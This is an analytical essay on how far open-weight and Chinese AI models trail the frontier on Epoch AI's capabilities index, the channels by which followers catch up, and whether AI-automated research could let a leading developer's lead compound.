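Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Few models take all the same benchmarks, and a benchmark stops separating the best models once they all score near 100%. The research institute Epoch AI gets round both problems with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which borrows a technique from school exams for comparing pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

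expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A program estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together by finding the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score rises as capability increases. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty (145.4), but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. By the formula, a model whose capability rises from 150 to 158 goes from 59% to 73% on WeirdML and from 72% to 93% on ARC-AGI.

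Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, so only differences between scores are meaningful. It reported that when the index began, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly doubling the length of task a model could complete. At that rate, a model 8 points ahead can complete tasks about three times as long.

Differences of a point or less between models are mostly noise. In June 2026, Epoch AI's figures had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By September, new test results had put Fable 5 ahead by 0.8 points, although neither model had changed.

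### From points to months

Epoch AI uses the index to calculate a lag for each calendar day. Its researchers take the best open-weight model available that day and find the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date. To allow for measurement error, they recalculate the index many times on randomly resampled scores and count the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these runs.

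In October 2025, they first estimated that the lag had averaged three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, they estimated a lag of four months, or 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11).

These figures look inconsistent. The best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that pace, gaining 8 points should take nearly seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9).

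On 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, with 151.0 points in the September version of the index. The leading model overall, GPT-5.5 Pro, had 161.7.

| Rule | When the clock starts | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| A statistical tie counts as a match | 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro overtook Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 5.5 months |
| The open model must score higher | 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro passed 151 | 6.3 months |
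| Divide the gap by 14 points a year | – | 9.2 months |

The first row treats Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro as tied because their error ranges overlap, which is a cruder check than Epoch's.

The tie rule explains most of the puzzle. Without it, Epoch's average for early 2026 increases from four months to six. The rest is partly because a trend line goes up every day, whereas the best actual score stays flat until somebody releases a better model. Just before Gemini 3 Pro came out, the best score was 150.3, nearly 4 points below the trend line, so the frontier passed 151 about 11 weeks later than the trend line did. The frontier also rose faster than usual between August 2025 and April 2026, at about 16 points a year.

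Both figures are legitimate, but a forecaster who compares a four-month lag from one source with a seven-month lag from another may mistake a difference in how the sources measure the lag for a trend.

### The same lag, a wider gap

A follower's lag can also grow in points while staying the same in months. Suppose a follower always matches the leader's score of six months earlier, and the leader's progress speeds up from 12 to 24 points a year after month 12. The gap then grows from 6 points at month 12 to 12 points at month 18, though the follower is still six months behind.

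| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap in months | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 144 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 162 | 156 | 6 | 6 |
| 18 | 174 | 162 | 6 | 12 |
| 24 | 186 | 174 | 6 | 12 |

The follower's lag in months is unchanged, but its gap in points has doubled. If 5 points still double the length of task a model can handle, the leader goes from handling tasks 2.3 times as long as the follower can to handling tasks 5.3 times as long. Customers choosing a model today care about the gap in points, while the lag in months better measures how quickly know-how spreads.

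Faster progress by the leading models can widen the gap in scores even when rivals copy them just as quickly, and something like this has already happened once. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by only about 6 points a year, so a six-month lag meant a gap of about 3 points. At the faster pace since then, the same lag would mean a gap of about 7 points.

### Longer lags on harder tests

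Open-weight models take longer to match closed models on tests that developers can't practise on. A comparison of 17 benchmarks recorded when the first closed model and the first open-weight model passed each score threshold. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 passed several thresholds in January 2025, 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. By 2026 the lag was 4–6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private questions. Both lags had grown since early 2025.

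The difference probably arises because developers of open models tune them more to public questions. If so, Epoch's four-month estimate is too short. The estimate from private questions may be somewhat too long, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosts, some of which run them badly.

The lag is also longer for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6–7 months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of 4–7 months for models released in spring and early summer, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. The two results may be consistent, because AISI matched the open models to closed ones from November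 2025 and February 2026 and warned that open models might not repeat the very large gains Anthropic and OpenAI made in April.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, did not repeat those results at first. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a joint test by UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When tested on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, it never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best models did so on about 20.

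The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that the gap between open and closed models widens and narrows in cycles. One developer pulls ahead with an advance, then the others work out what it did and catch up. If so, a lag measured over a few months depends heavily on where in the cycle those months fall, and the change from three months to four is too small to show that copying has slowed.

### The lag of Chinese developers

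Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese developers keep their best models closed. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Epoch's index gives a similar lag under the strict rule. V4 Pro scored 149.2, a level the frontier had passed 8.5 months earlier with GPT-5.

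The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 seemed to change this. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in front-end coding tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the analyst scaling01, shows how much the measured gap depends on the test. Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind the American frontier on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding tasks, and 4.4–5.3 months behind on the ECI.

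Those estimates measure how long ago the leaders had the capabilities the follower has now. The analyst also made a forward estimate of when Chinese models would match the best American model of April 2026. Extending the trend lines gave March 2027, 11 months later. A forward estimate is more useful for predicting future leads, but it is a forecast that a single strong release can change by months.

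### Changes of rank among developers

As of 13 August 2026, the best model from each of eight developers had these scores on the ECI. The lags follow the strict rule and are calculated from Epoch AI's list of releases.

| Developer | Best score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 161.7 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Moonshot | 157.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Google | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
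| Alibaba | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| xAI | 156.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Meta | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.2 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were effectively tied, and six others were within about two points of each other. Google's position probably understates its ability, since its best entry came from its smaller, cheaper Flash line.

Several of these developers had once been much closer to the top. Meta was 1 point behind in July 2024 and 11.6 behind the following April. DeepSeek went from 3 points behind in January 2025 to 12.5 in April 2026. xAI was 0.6 points behind in July 2025 with Grok 4, but 9.6 behind by late April 2026. Epoch speculatively estimates that training Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computing as training GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 3 points higher. All three had regained some ground by August 2026, but the French developer Mistral had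 not. It was 2.5 points behind in July 2024 and 20 behind two years later.

The lead changes often, at least among models. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI found that none of the 17 models that led after it held the lead for more than 98 days, and that their median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

The leading developer changes much less often than the leading model, because a developer often replaces its own model at the top. Based on Epoch's release dates, OpenAI had the best model on about 82% of the days between GPT-4's release and 13 August 2026, or about 75% without GPT-4's long lead. Anthropic and Google took the lead four times before June 2026, and each time OpenAI took it back within 12 weeks. This is the best evidence for persistence in the record, but some of the leads are too small to be significant, and the count excludes any models that developers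 kept for internal use.

If a lead compounded, the leading developer would improve fastest, but OpenAI has not done so despite its long stay at the top. In scaling01's trend lines, OpenAI gained 14.3 points a year, Z.ai 16.2 and Moonshot 13.8. Anthropic gained 18.1, or 25 with its April model included, mostly while it was behind.

The newest scores show that a developer can take the lead and be matched within about a week. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, up from the previous best of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The trend line for that date was about 168, which put the model roughly five months ahead of trend. By 17 November, OpenAI's next release had roughly tied it, according to Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked that release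 second on its own index.

### How followers catch up

Followers catch up with far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If training computing grows 4.1-fold a year, Korinek and Vipra's figure, a tenfold shortfall would mean a lag of about 20 months (ln 10 ÷ ln 4.1 = 1.63 years). The measured lags are less than half that, so followers must be saving computing power somehow.

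Published research and imitation are one way rivals catch up. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less computing. Just knowing that something works saves followers from paying for failed attempts. But leaders read their rivals' papers too, and imitation still takes a new training run of perhaps three months.

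Researchers who change jobs also carry know-how between the leading labs and their rivals. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, for example, but the leaders can pay more. Epoch estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.

Newcomers benefit most from open weights because they can study and build on a working model instead of starting from scratch. Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted in Willison (2025), says that many Chinese companies got close to the best open models in only about six months, and that some had started only after DeepSeek's success.

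Distillation probably saves the most. A developer collects a stronger model's answers, often by the million, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes little data. Epoch estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Distillation works less well when the model being trained is smaller. On a set of competition maths problems, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

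Epoch's newsletter guesses that distillation lets developers get several times more out of the same computing power, but not enough to cover the whole tenfold gap. If the factor were three, the 20-month lag would shrink to about 10 months. The newsletter calls its evidence patchy, which seems right. Distillation can't take a developer past the model it copies from, so by itself it can shorten a lag but not turn it into a lead.

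Followers have also rented computing power. Data centres outside China let Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips without importing them, which American export controls restrict.

### Narrower channels

Since the autumn of 2026, American policy has targeted the last two channels. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes the first change in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

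*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The sources have an interest in the outcome, and no release has yet tested their claim.

If it is right, the effect on the lag would be large, because the lag grows until the next model is released. Suppose Moonshot is five months behind whenever it releases a model. If it releases one every six months, its lag grows from 5 months to 11 between releases and averages 8. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows from 5 months to 17 and averages 11. The lag would be even longer if less computing power also made each new model weaker.

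The campaign against distillation is harder to assess. The Decoder reported in the summer that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies in September, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial" scale. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing models.

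In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official calls distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several. If a crackdown on distillation succeeds and Chinese models still lag by about five months through 2027, that would suggest distillation mattered less than the official thinks.

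Some developers are moving away from open weights by choice. Meta, once the best-known advocate of open models, released its Muse Spark models in 2026 only as a service, and Alibaba has been moving the same way. These decisions also change the measured lag without any change in the models' capabilities. On 28 May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which customers could use but not download, scored 153.6. Had Alibaba released its weights, the best open-weight model would have been 8.2 points behind the leader instead of 10.7. Companies can also move toward open weights, as Baidu did when it began releasing weights after DeepSeek, having previously been committed to closed models.

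All the lags reported here come from before the November rule took effect, so they measure how quickly rivals caught up while they could still rent the best chips.

### What an agreed slowdown would do to a lead

Leaders of several AI companies have publicly supported slowing development for the sake of safety. Chatbot subscribers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the merged SpaceX and xAI), alleging that this support amounts to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). A slowdown could protect the leading developers or erode their lead, depending on which companies it binds.

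The formula used earlier for the older divergence gives a rough estimate of how fast followers catch up. If the frontier advances by a fixed amount p each month and followers close a fraction d of the gap each month, the gap settles at p ÷ d. A pace of 14 points a year is about 1.17 points a month, so a steady gap of 8 points implies that followers close about 14.6% of it each month.

| | Frontier's pace, points per year | Share of the gap that followers close per month | Where the gap settles |
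|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 14 | 14.6% | 8 points |
| Leaders halve their pace | 7 | 14.6% | 4 points |
| Leaders halve their pace, followers' catch-up falls by two thirds | 7 | 4.9% | 12 points |

In the second row, the leaders hold back and their rivals don't, so the lead halves. If the leaders stopped completely for a year, the lead would shrink to about 1.2 points. A shrinking lead is the usual worry about an agreement that left out Chinese developers.

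The third row describes a slowdown that comes with rules on who may train large models, less access to the leaders' models, or tighter limits on chips. The leaders progress at half speed, but their lead grows by half. Safety rules could have this effect unintentionally, for example if a licence costs the same for small and large developers. A court or regulator judging such an agreement would therefore need to consider how it affects followers as well as how much it slows the frontier.

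### Years in the older record, months in this one

In the OECD's older data, firms below the frontier closed roughly 10–15% of their productivity gap per year. AI followers seem to close about the same fraction of their gap in a month. The monthly figure is the catch-up rate, d, minus whatever the leader gains from being ahead, a, and it assumes a steady gap. Because this figure is well above zero, the data so far fit a persistent lead better than a compounding one.

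Catch-up in the older record looks even slower when the gap is expressed in years. In 2013, frontier manufacturers produced 3.6 times as much per worker as the average firm below the frontier, and the frontier firms' productivity had been growing by 2.8% a year. At that rate, they would have taken about 46 years to grow from the average firm's level to their own (ln 3.6 ÷ 0.028).

Much of the contrast arises because the OECD measured the average of all firms below the frontier, including many that were not trying to reach it, whereas the AI lags describe the best follower. In August 2026, the best model from Mistral, a weaker developer, was at a level that the frontier had passed 20 months earlier.

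The two records also measure different things. Productivity depends on management, customers and prices as well as technology, whereas the ECI measures only how well a product does on tests, many of them public. A developer can match a rival's score within months and still have few customers, higher running costs and no profit. The company accounts cover twenty years, including booms and a financial crisis, while the AI record covers less than four years, during which investors would fund almost any attempt to catch up.

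Part of the difference is probably real, though. A retailer could not buy access to Walmart's stock-control system and ask it a million questions in order to copy it, but an AI developer can do that with a rival's model for as long as the rival will sell to it.

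## Testing whether AI-run research widens a lead

An AI model can do part of the work of building its successor, which could widen its developer's lead. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that in this way "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". This has no close counterpart among the older firms. A retailer's stock-control system, for example, helps to run its shops but doesn't design the next system.

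The argument combines two claims that people often merge, that AI speeds up AI research and that it speeds up the leader's research more than its rivals'. If every developer's research goes twice as fast, the gap in points between them stays the same. A lead would compound only if the second claim were true, and nearly all the evidence is about the first.

### A model with two developers

Suppose a leader and a follower each use their own best model to do research. We measure the gap between those models in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

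leader's monthly gain = p × (1 + s × (1 − k) × gap)

follower's monthly gain = p + d × gap

Here p is what either developer would gain in a month with a model as good as the follower's. Each point of lead speeds up the leader's research by s, because its staff work with a better assistant. Computing limits take away a share k of that extra speed, since experiments have to wait for chips. Leakage, d, is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

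gap(next) = (1 + p × s × (1 − k) − d) × gap

This is the earlier lead formula, with a, the leader's gain from being ahead, written as p × s × (1 − k). The two cases below use invented values, with p at 1.2 points a month and s at 10% in both.

| Month | Mild computing limits, little leakage (k = 0.3, d = 0.05) | Tighter limits, more leakage (k = 0.5, d = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 points | 8.0 points |
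| 6 | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 11.9 | 3.8 |
| 24 | 17.8 | 1.8 |

In the first case a is 8.4% a month, which beats leakage of 5%. In the second it is 6%, against leakage of 12%.

Speeding up both developers' research equally can change the second result. If both go twice as fast, p becomes 2.4, a rises to 12% and the gap stops closing. The leader's relative advantage stays the same but yields more points each month. So the acceleration described in the first claim can help cause compounding if copying takes as long as before. If AI also doubles the speed of copying, the gap closes by 12% a month instead of 6%.

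The model also assumes that the follower can use only its own AI models. If the leader sells its best AI model, rivals' programmers can use the same assistant as the leader's own staff, and s has no effect, however far apart the companies' own models are. Compounding depends on the gap between the leader's internal tools and the best tools a rival can rent.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as a way for outsiders to track how far AI is building its own successors. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that the company will update the figure regularly.

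IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its AI research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude studied how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on Epoch AI's scale of automation. At the level called "leads", the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates", the level below, or higher, but none was fully autonomous.

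Claude was therefore grading its own performance. A scale with a few levels can also exaggerate change, because a modest improvement can push many kinds of task over the same boundary at once. No other developer has published the same measure, so the figure can't show whether Anthropic is further along than its rivals.

The figures on code have a similar limit. Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and Anthropic put the share of code contributions at over 90% for September. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1% or less. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AI agent AlphaEvolve found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. All three companies use AI to build AI, which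 supports the first claim, but their figures measure different things and can't be used to rank them.

Choosing what to research may be harder to automate than writing code. Anthropic tested this by comparing Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched or beat the human 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

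### How much faster the research goes

The best outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal test scores, the computing power used for training, and staff numbers.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted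 for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration.

With every developer's models included, the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference other than the leader pulling away. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Anthropic also spent much of the period behind OpenAI, and a developer that moves from second place to first always has a steeper trend than the frontier.

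Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This makes the 80% hard to check. It also suggests that Anthropic worries rivals could use the information if it leaked.

Estimates of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research differ, even when made a few months apart. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires progress at twice the best sustained rate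 from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has passed that threshold too. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

Cotra also calculates how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress doubles. Models improve through better methods and larger training runs. If each normally supplies half the progress, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Better methods need researchers and experiments. If these matter equally, and the number of experiments doesn't change, tripling the pace of improvement takes nine times the labour (√9 = 3). Cotra gives a range of four to nine to allow for uncertainty, then raises her guess to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally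 put their own speed-up at about twelve.

People are poor judges of their own speed. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) gave a median estimate that AI tools made them three times as fast, but they thought the tools raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew of earlier research on this kind of overestimate, gave the lowest answers. Experiments can be biased too. METR (2026) discounted its trial with software developers because many refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so the trial likely underestimates the speed-up.

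### More code than finished software

The amount of code is an even weaker measure of progress. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, analysed what this implies about the speed of research, and the discussion of his analysis included this example. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and AI makes coding instant. They can then spend all their time on the other half of the job, which doubles the number of projects and the code they need. If nothing else gets faster, any increase beyond double is code they would not have thought worth writing before, such as tests of unlikely ideas.

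The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, measured AI's effect on software development outside the AI labs. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If releases rise as a fixed power of coding activity, the exponent is about 0.25 (ln 1.3 ÷ ln 2.8), so doubling coding activity adds about 19% to releases. The rest of the work (deciding what to build, reviewing, testing) evidently limited the increase in releases.

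AI research might suffer less from this bottleneck, because an automatic test can often tell whether a change to a training method worked. But with the same exponent of 0.25, ten times as much coding would raise output only 1.8-fold. Someone who saw only the tenfold figure would greatly overestimate how much a leader's coding tools could widen its lead.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

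Eth and Davidson, at the research organisation Forethought, argued in 2025 that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, progress in AI software could keep accelerating even without more computing power. Their argument depends on the return to research, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If the return is high enough, better AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding improvements slows it down.

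Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turned this into a condition that one can check against data:

return to research × gain in research per point of ECI × ECI points per unit of software progress > 1

They estimate the return at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the middle term must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, which means each extra point must make research about 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of their own speed-up, they estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. By this estimate the acceleration is not self-sustaining, though they believe the gain is increasing.

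The answer depends heavily on the inputs. One cited estimate puts software progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise the return to 2.1 and lower the requirement to about 7%. The present 9% already meets that. But the tenfold estimate fits badly with the other numbers. With training computing power growing fourfold a year, it implies the best score should rise about 24 points a year (6.5 × (ln 4 + ln 10)). The threefold estimate implies about 16, much closer to the 14 measured since 2024.

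A self-sustaining acceleration would not necessarily lengthen a lead measured in months, since a follower could go through the same acceleration a little later. A lead can also compound without such an acceleration, as it does in the two-developer model whenever a exceeds d.

Taking 9% as a rough value for s in that model, progress of 14 points a year, or about 1.17 a month, gives an a of at most 10.5% a month, and about half that if computing limits took away half the gain. Even these figures are probably too high, because part of each month's progress comes from larger training runs, which a better research assistant doesn't speed up. The lead would compound if d, the monthly rate at which followers copy, were lower than a. The 15% a month calculated earlier for AI followers can't be used as d, because it counted all their gains as catch-up, including those from their own research.

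### Computing power as the bottleneck

The main reply to Eth and Davidson is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents Epoch AI's version of the objection. If insight and experiments complement each other, a software-driven acceleration lasts only until experiments run short.

The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments indefinitely, while below 1 it can do so only up to a limit. Epoch AI had no good estimate for AI research, so it cited estimates from other parts of the economy, such as American manufacturing, where the elasticity between machinery and labour is about 0.7.

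Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power for AI directly, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would mean that thinking can easily replace experiments. Their second measured experiments relative to the size of the leading models, since a useful test may need a nearly full-sized model, and was indistinguishable from zero. The table shows how much research output would rise in each case if AI multiplied research labour while computing power stayed the same, with the two inputs weighted equally at the start.

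| Elasticity | Where it comes from | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, second version | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | American manufacturing | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 1 | Cotra's assumption | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, first version | 4.6 | 35 |

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The two sources may define research differently, but a disagreement this large makes the second version hard to trust, because it depends most on that ratio.

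METR's findings provide a separate check. If AI is the main cause of a doubling in Anthropic's progress, methods must be improving two to three times as fast, which rules out an elasticity of zero unless Anthropic's experiments also multiplied. If the staff's twelvefold speed-up is roughly right, the result fits an elasticity of 0.7 or 1. Those two values predict similar results today but very different ones later, because at 0.7 no amount of extra labour could raise output more than about fivefold.

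Josephson, writing as a guest in Epoch AI's newsletter, argues that the effect of AI-run research depends largely on whether improvements found on small models still work on large ones. If they do, a developer with modest computing power can test thousands of ideas on small models. If they don't, the advantage goes to whoever has the most chips, and having a better model adds little. A computing bottleneck would therefore make it harder for a lead in models to compound through research, but the leaders would keep their advantage in computing power.

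Other bottlenecks would make the leader's gain temporary. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where AI can improve only some parts of the process. Suppose a training run takes 100 days, split evenly between two steps, and AI makes one step ten times as efficient. The run falls to 55 days. Another tenfold improvement in that step saves only 4.5 more days. The leader gets close to the 50-day minimum first, and its rivals then catch up while it waits for progress on the other step.

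In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), greater efficiency lets a developer run more AI researchers, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the extreme case where people must do 30% of the work at their old speed, adding AI researchers can make research at most 3.3 times as fast. A better model that cuts the human share to 15% doubles that limit, and a follower with cheaper models could not make up the difference by running more of them. However, the paper leaves out limits on experiments, so it probably overstates the benefit of a better model.

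### Models that outsiders cannot use

Rivals can't rent or distil a model that its developer keeps for internal use. Withholding a model therefore raises a and lowers d, which makes it the most plausible way for a research lead to compound. Some knowledge still leaks when staff change jobs.

Withholding a model from sale also costs the developer revenue, which, as Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, pays for more computing power. The developer has to weigh the advantage in research against the chips it could have bought. Selling to a few selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, brings in some money while keeping the model away from most competitors.

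Public measures miss these models or record them late. Todd noted in May that Epoch AI had no official score for Mythos, so the ECI left out what may have been the strongest model then in use. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the results from public models alone could look like a single jump with no change in the pace of progress. Adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Tests also have upper limits. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, is unreliable above 16 hours.

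Suppose a leader finishes a model in January, uses it in its own research and sells it from April. A follower finishes and releases an equally good model in June. The public lag is two months, but the real lag is five. If the leader later cuts its release delay from three months to one, its public lead grows by two months even though its research has not sped up. A change in release policy can therefore make the lead appear to grow or shrink.

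Measuring the real gap between developers would require internal scores from at least two of them on the same date. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If OpenAI or Google gave similar access, evaluators could compare how much each company's research is sped up by the tools only it has.
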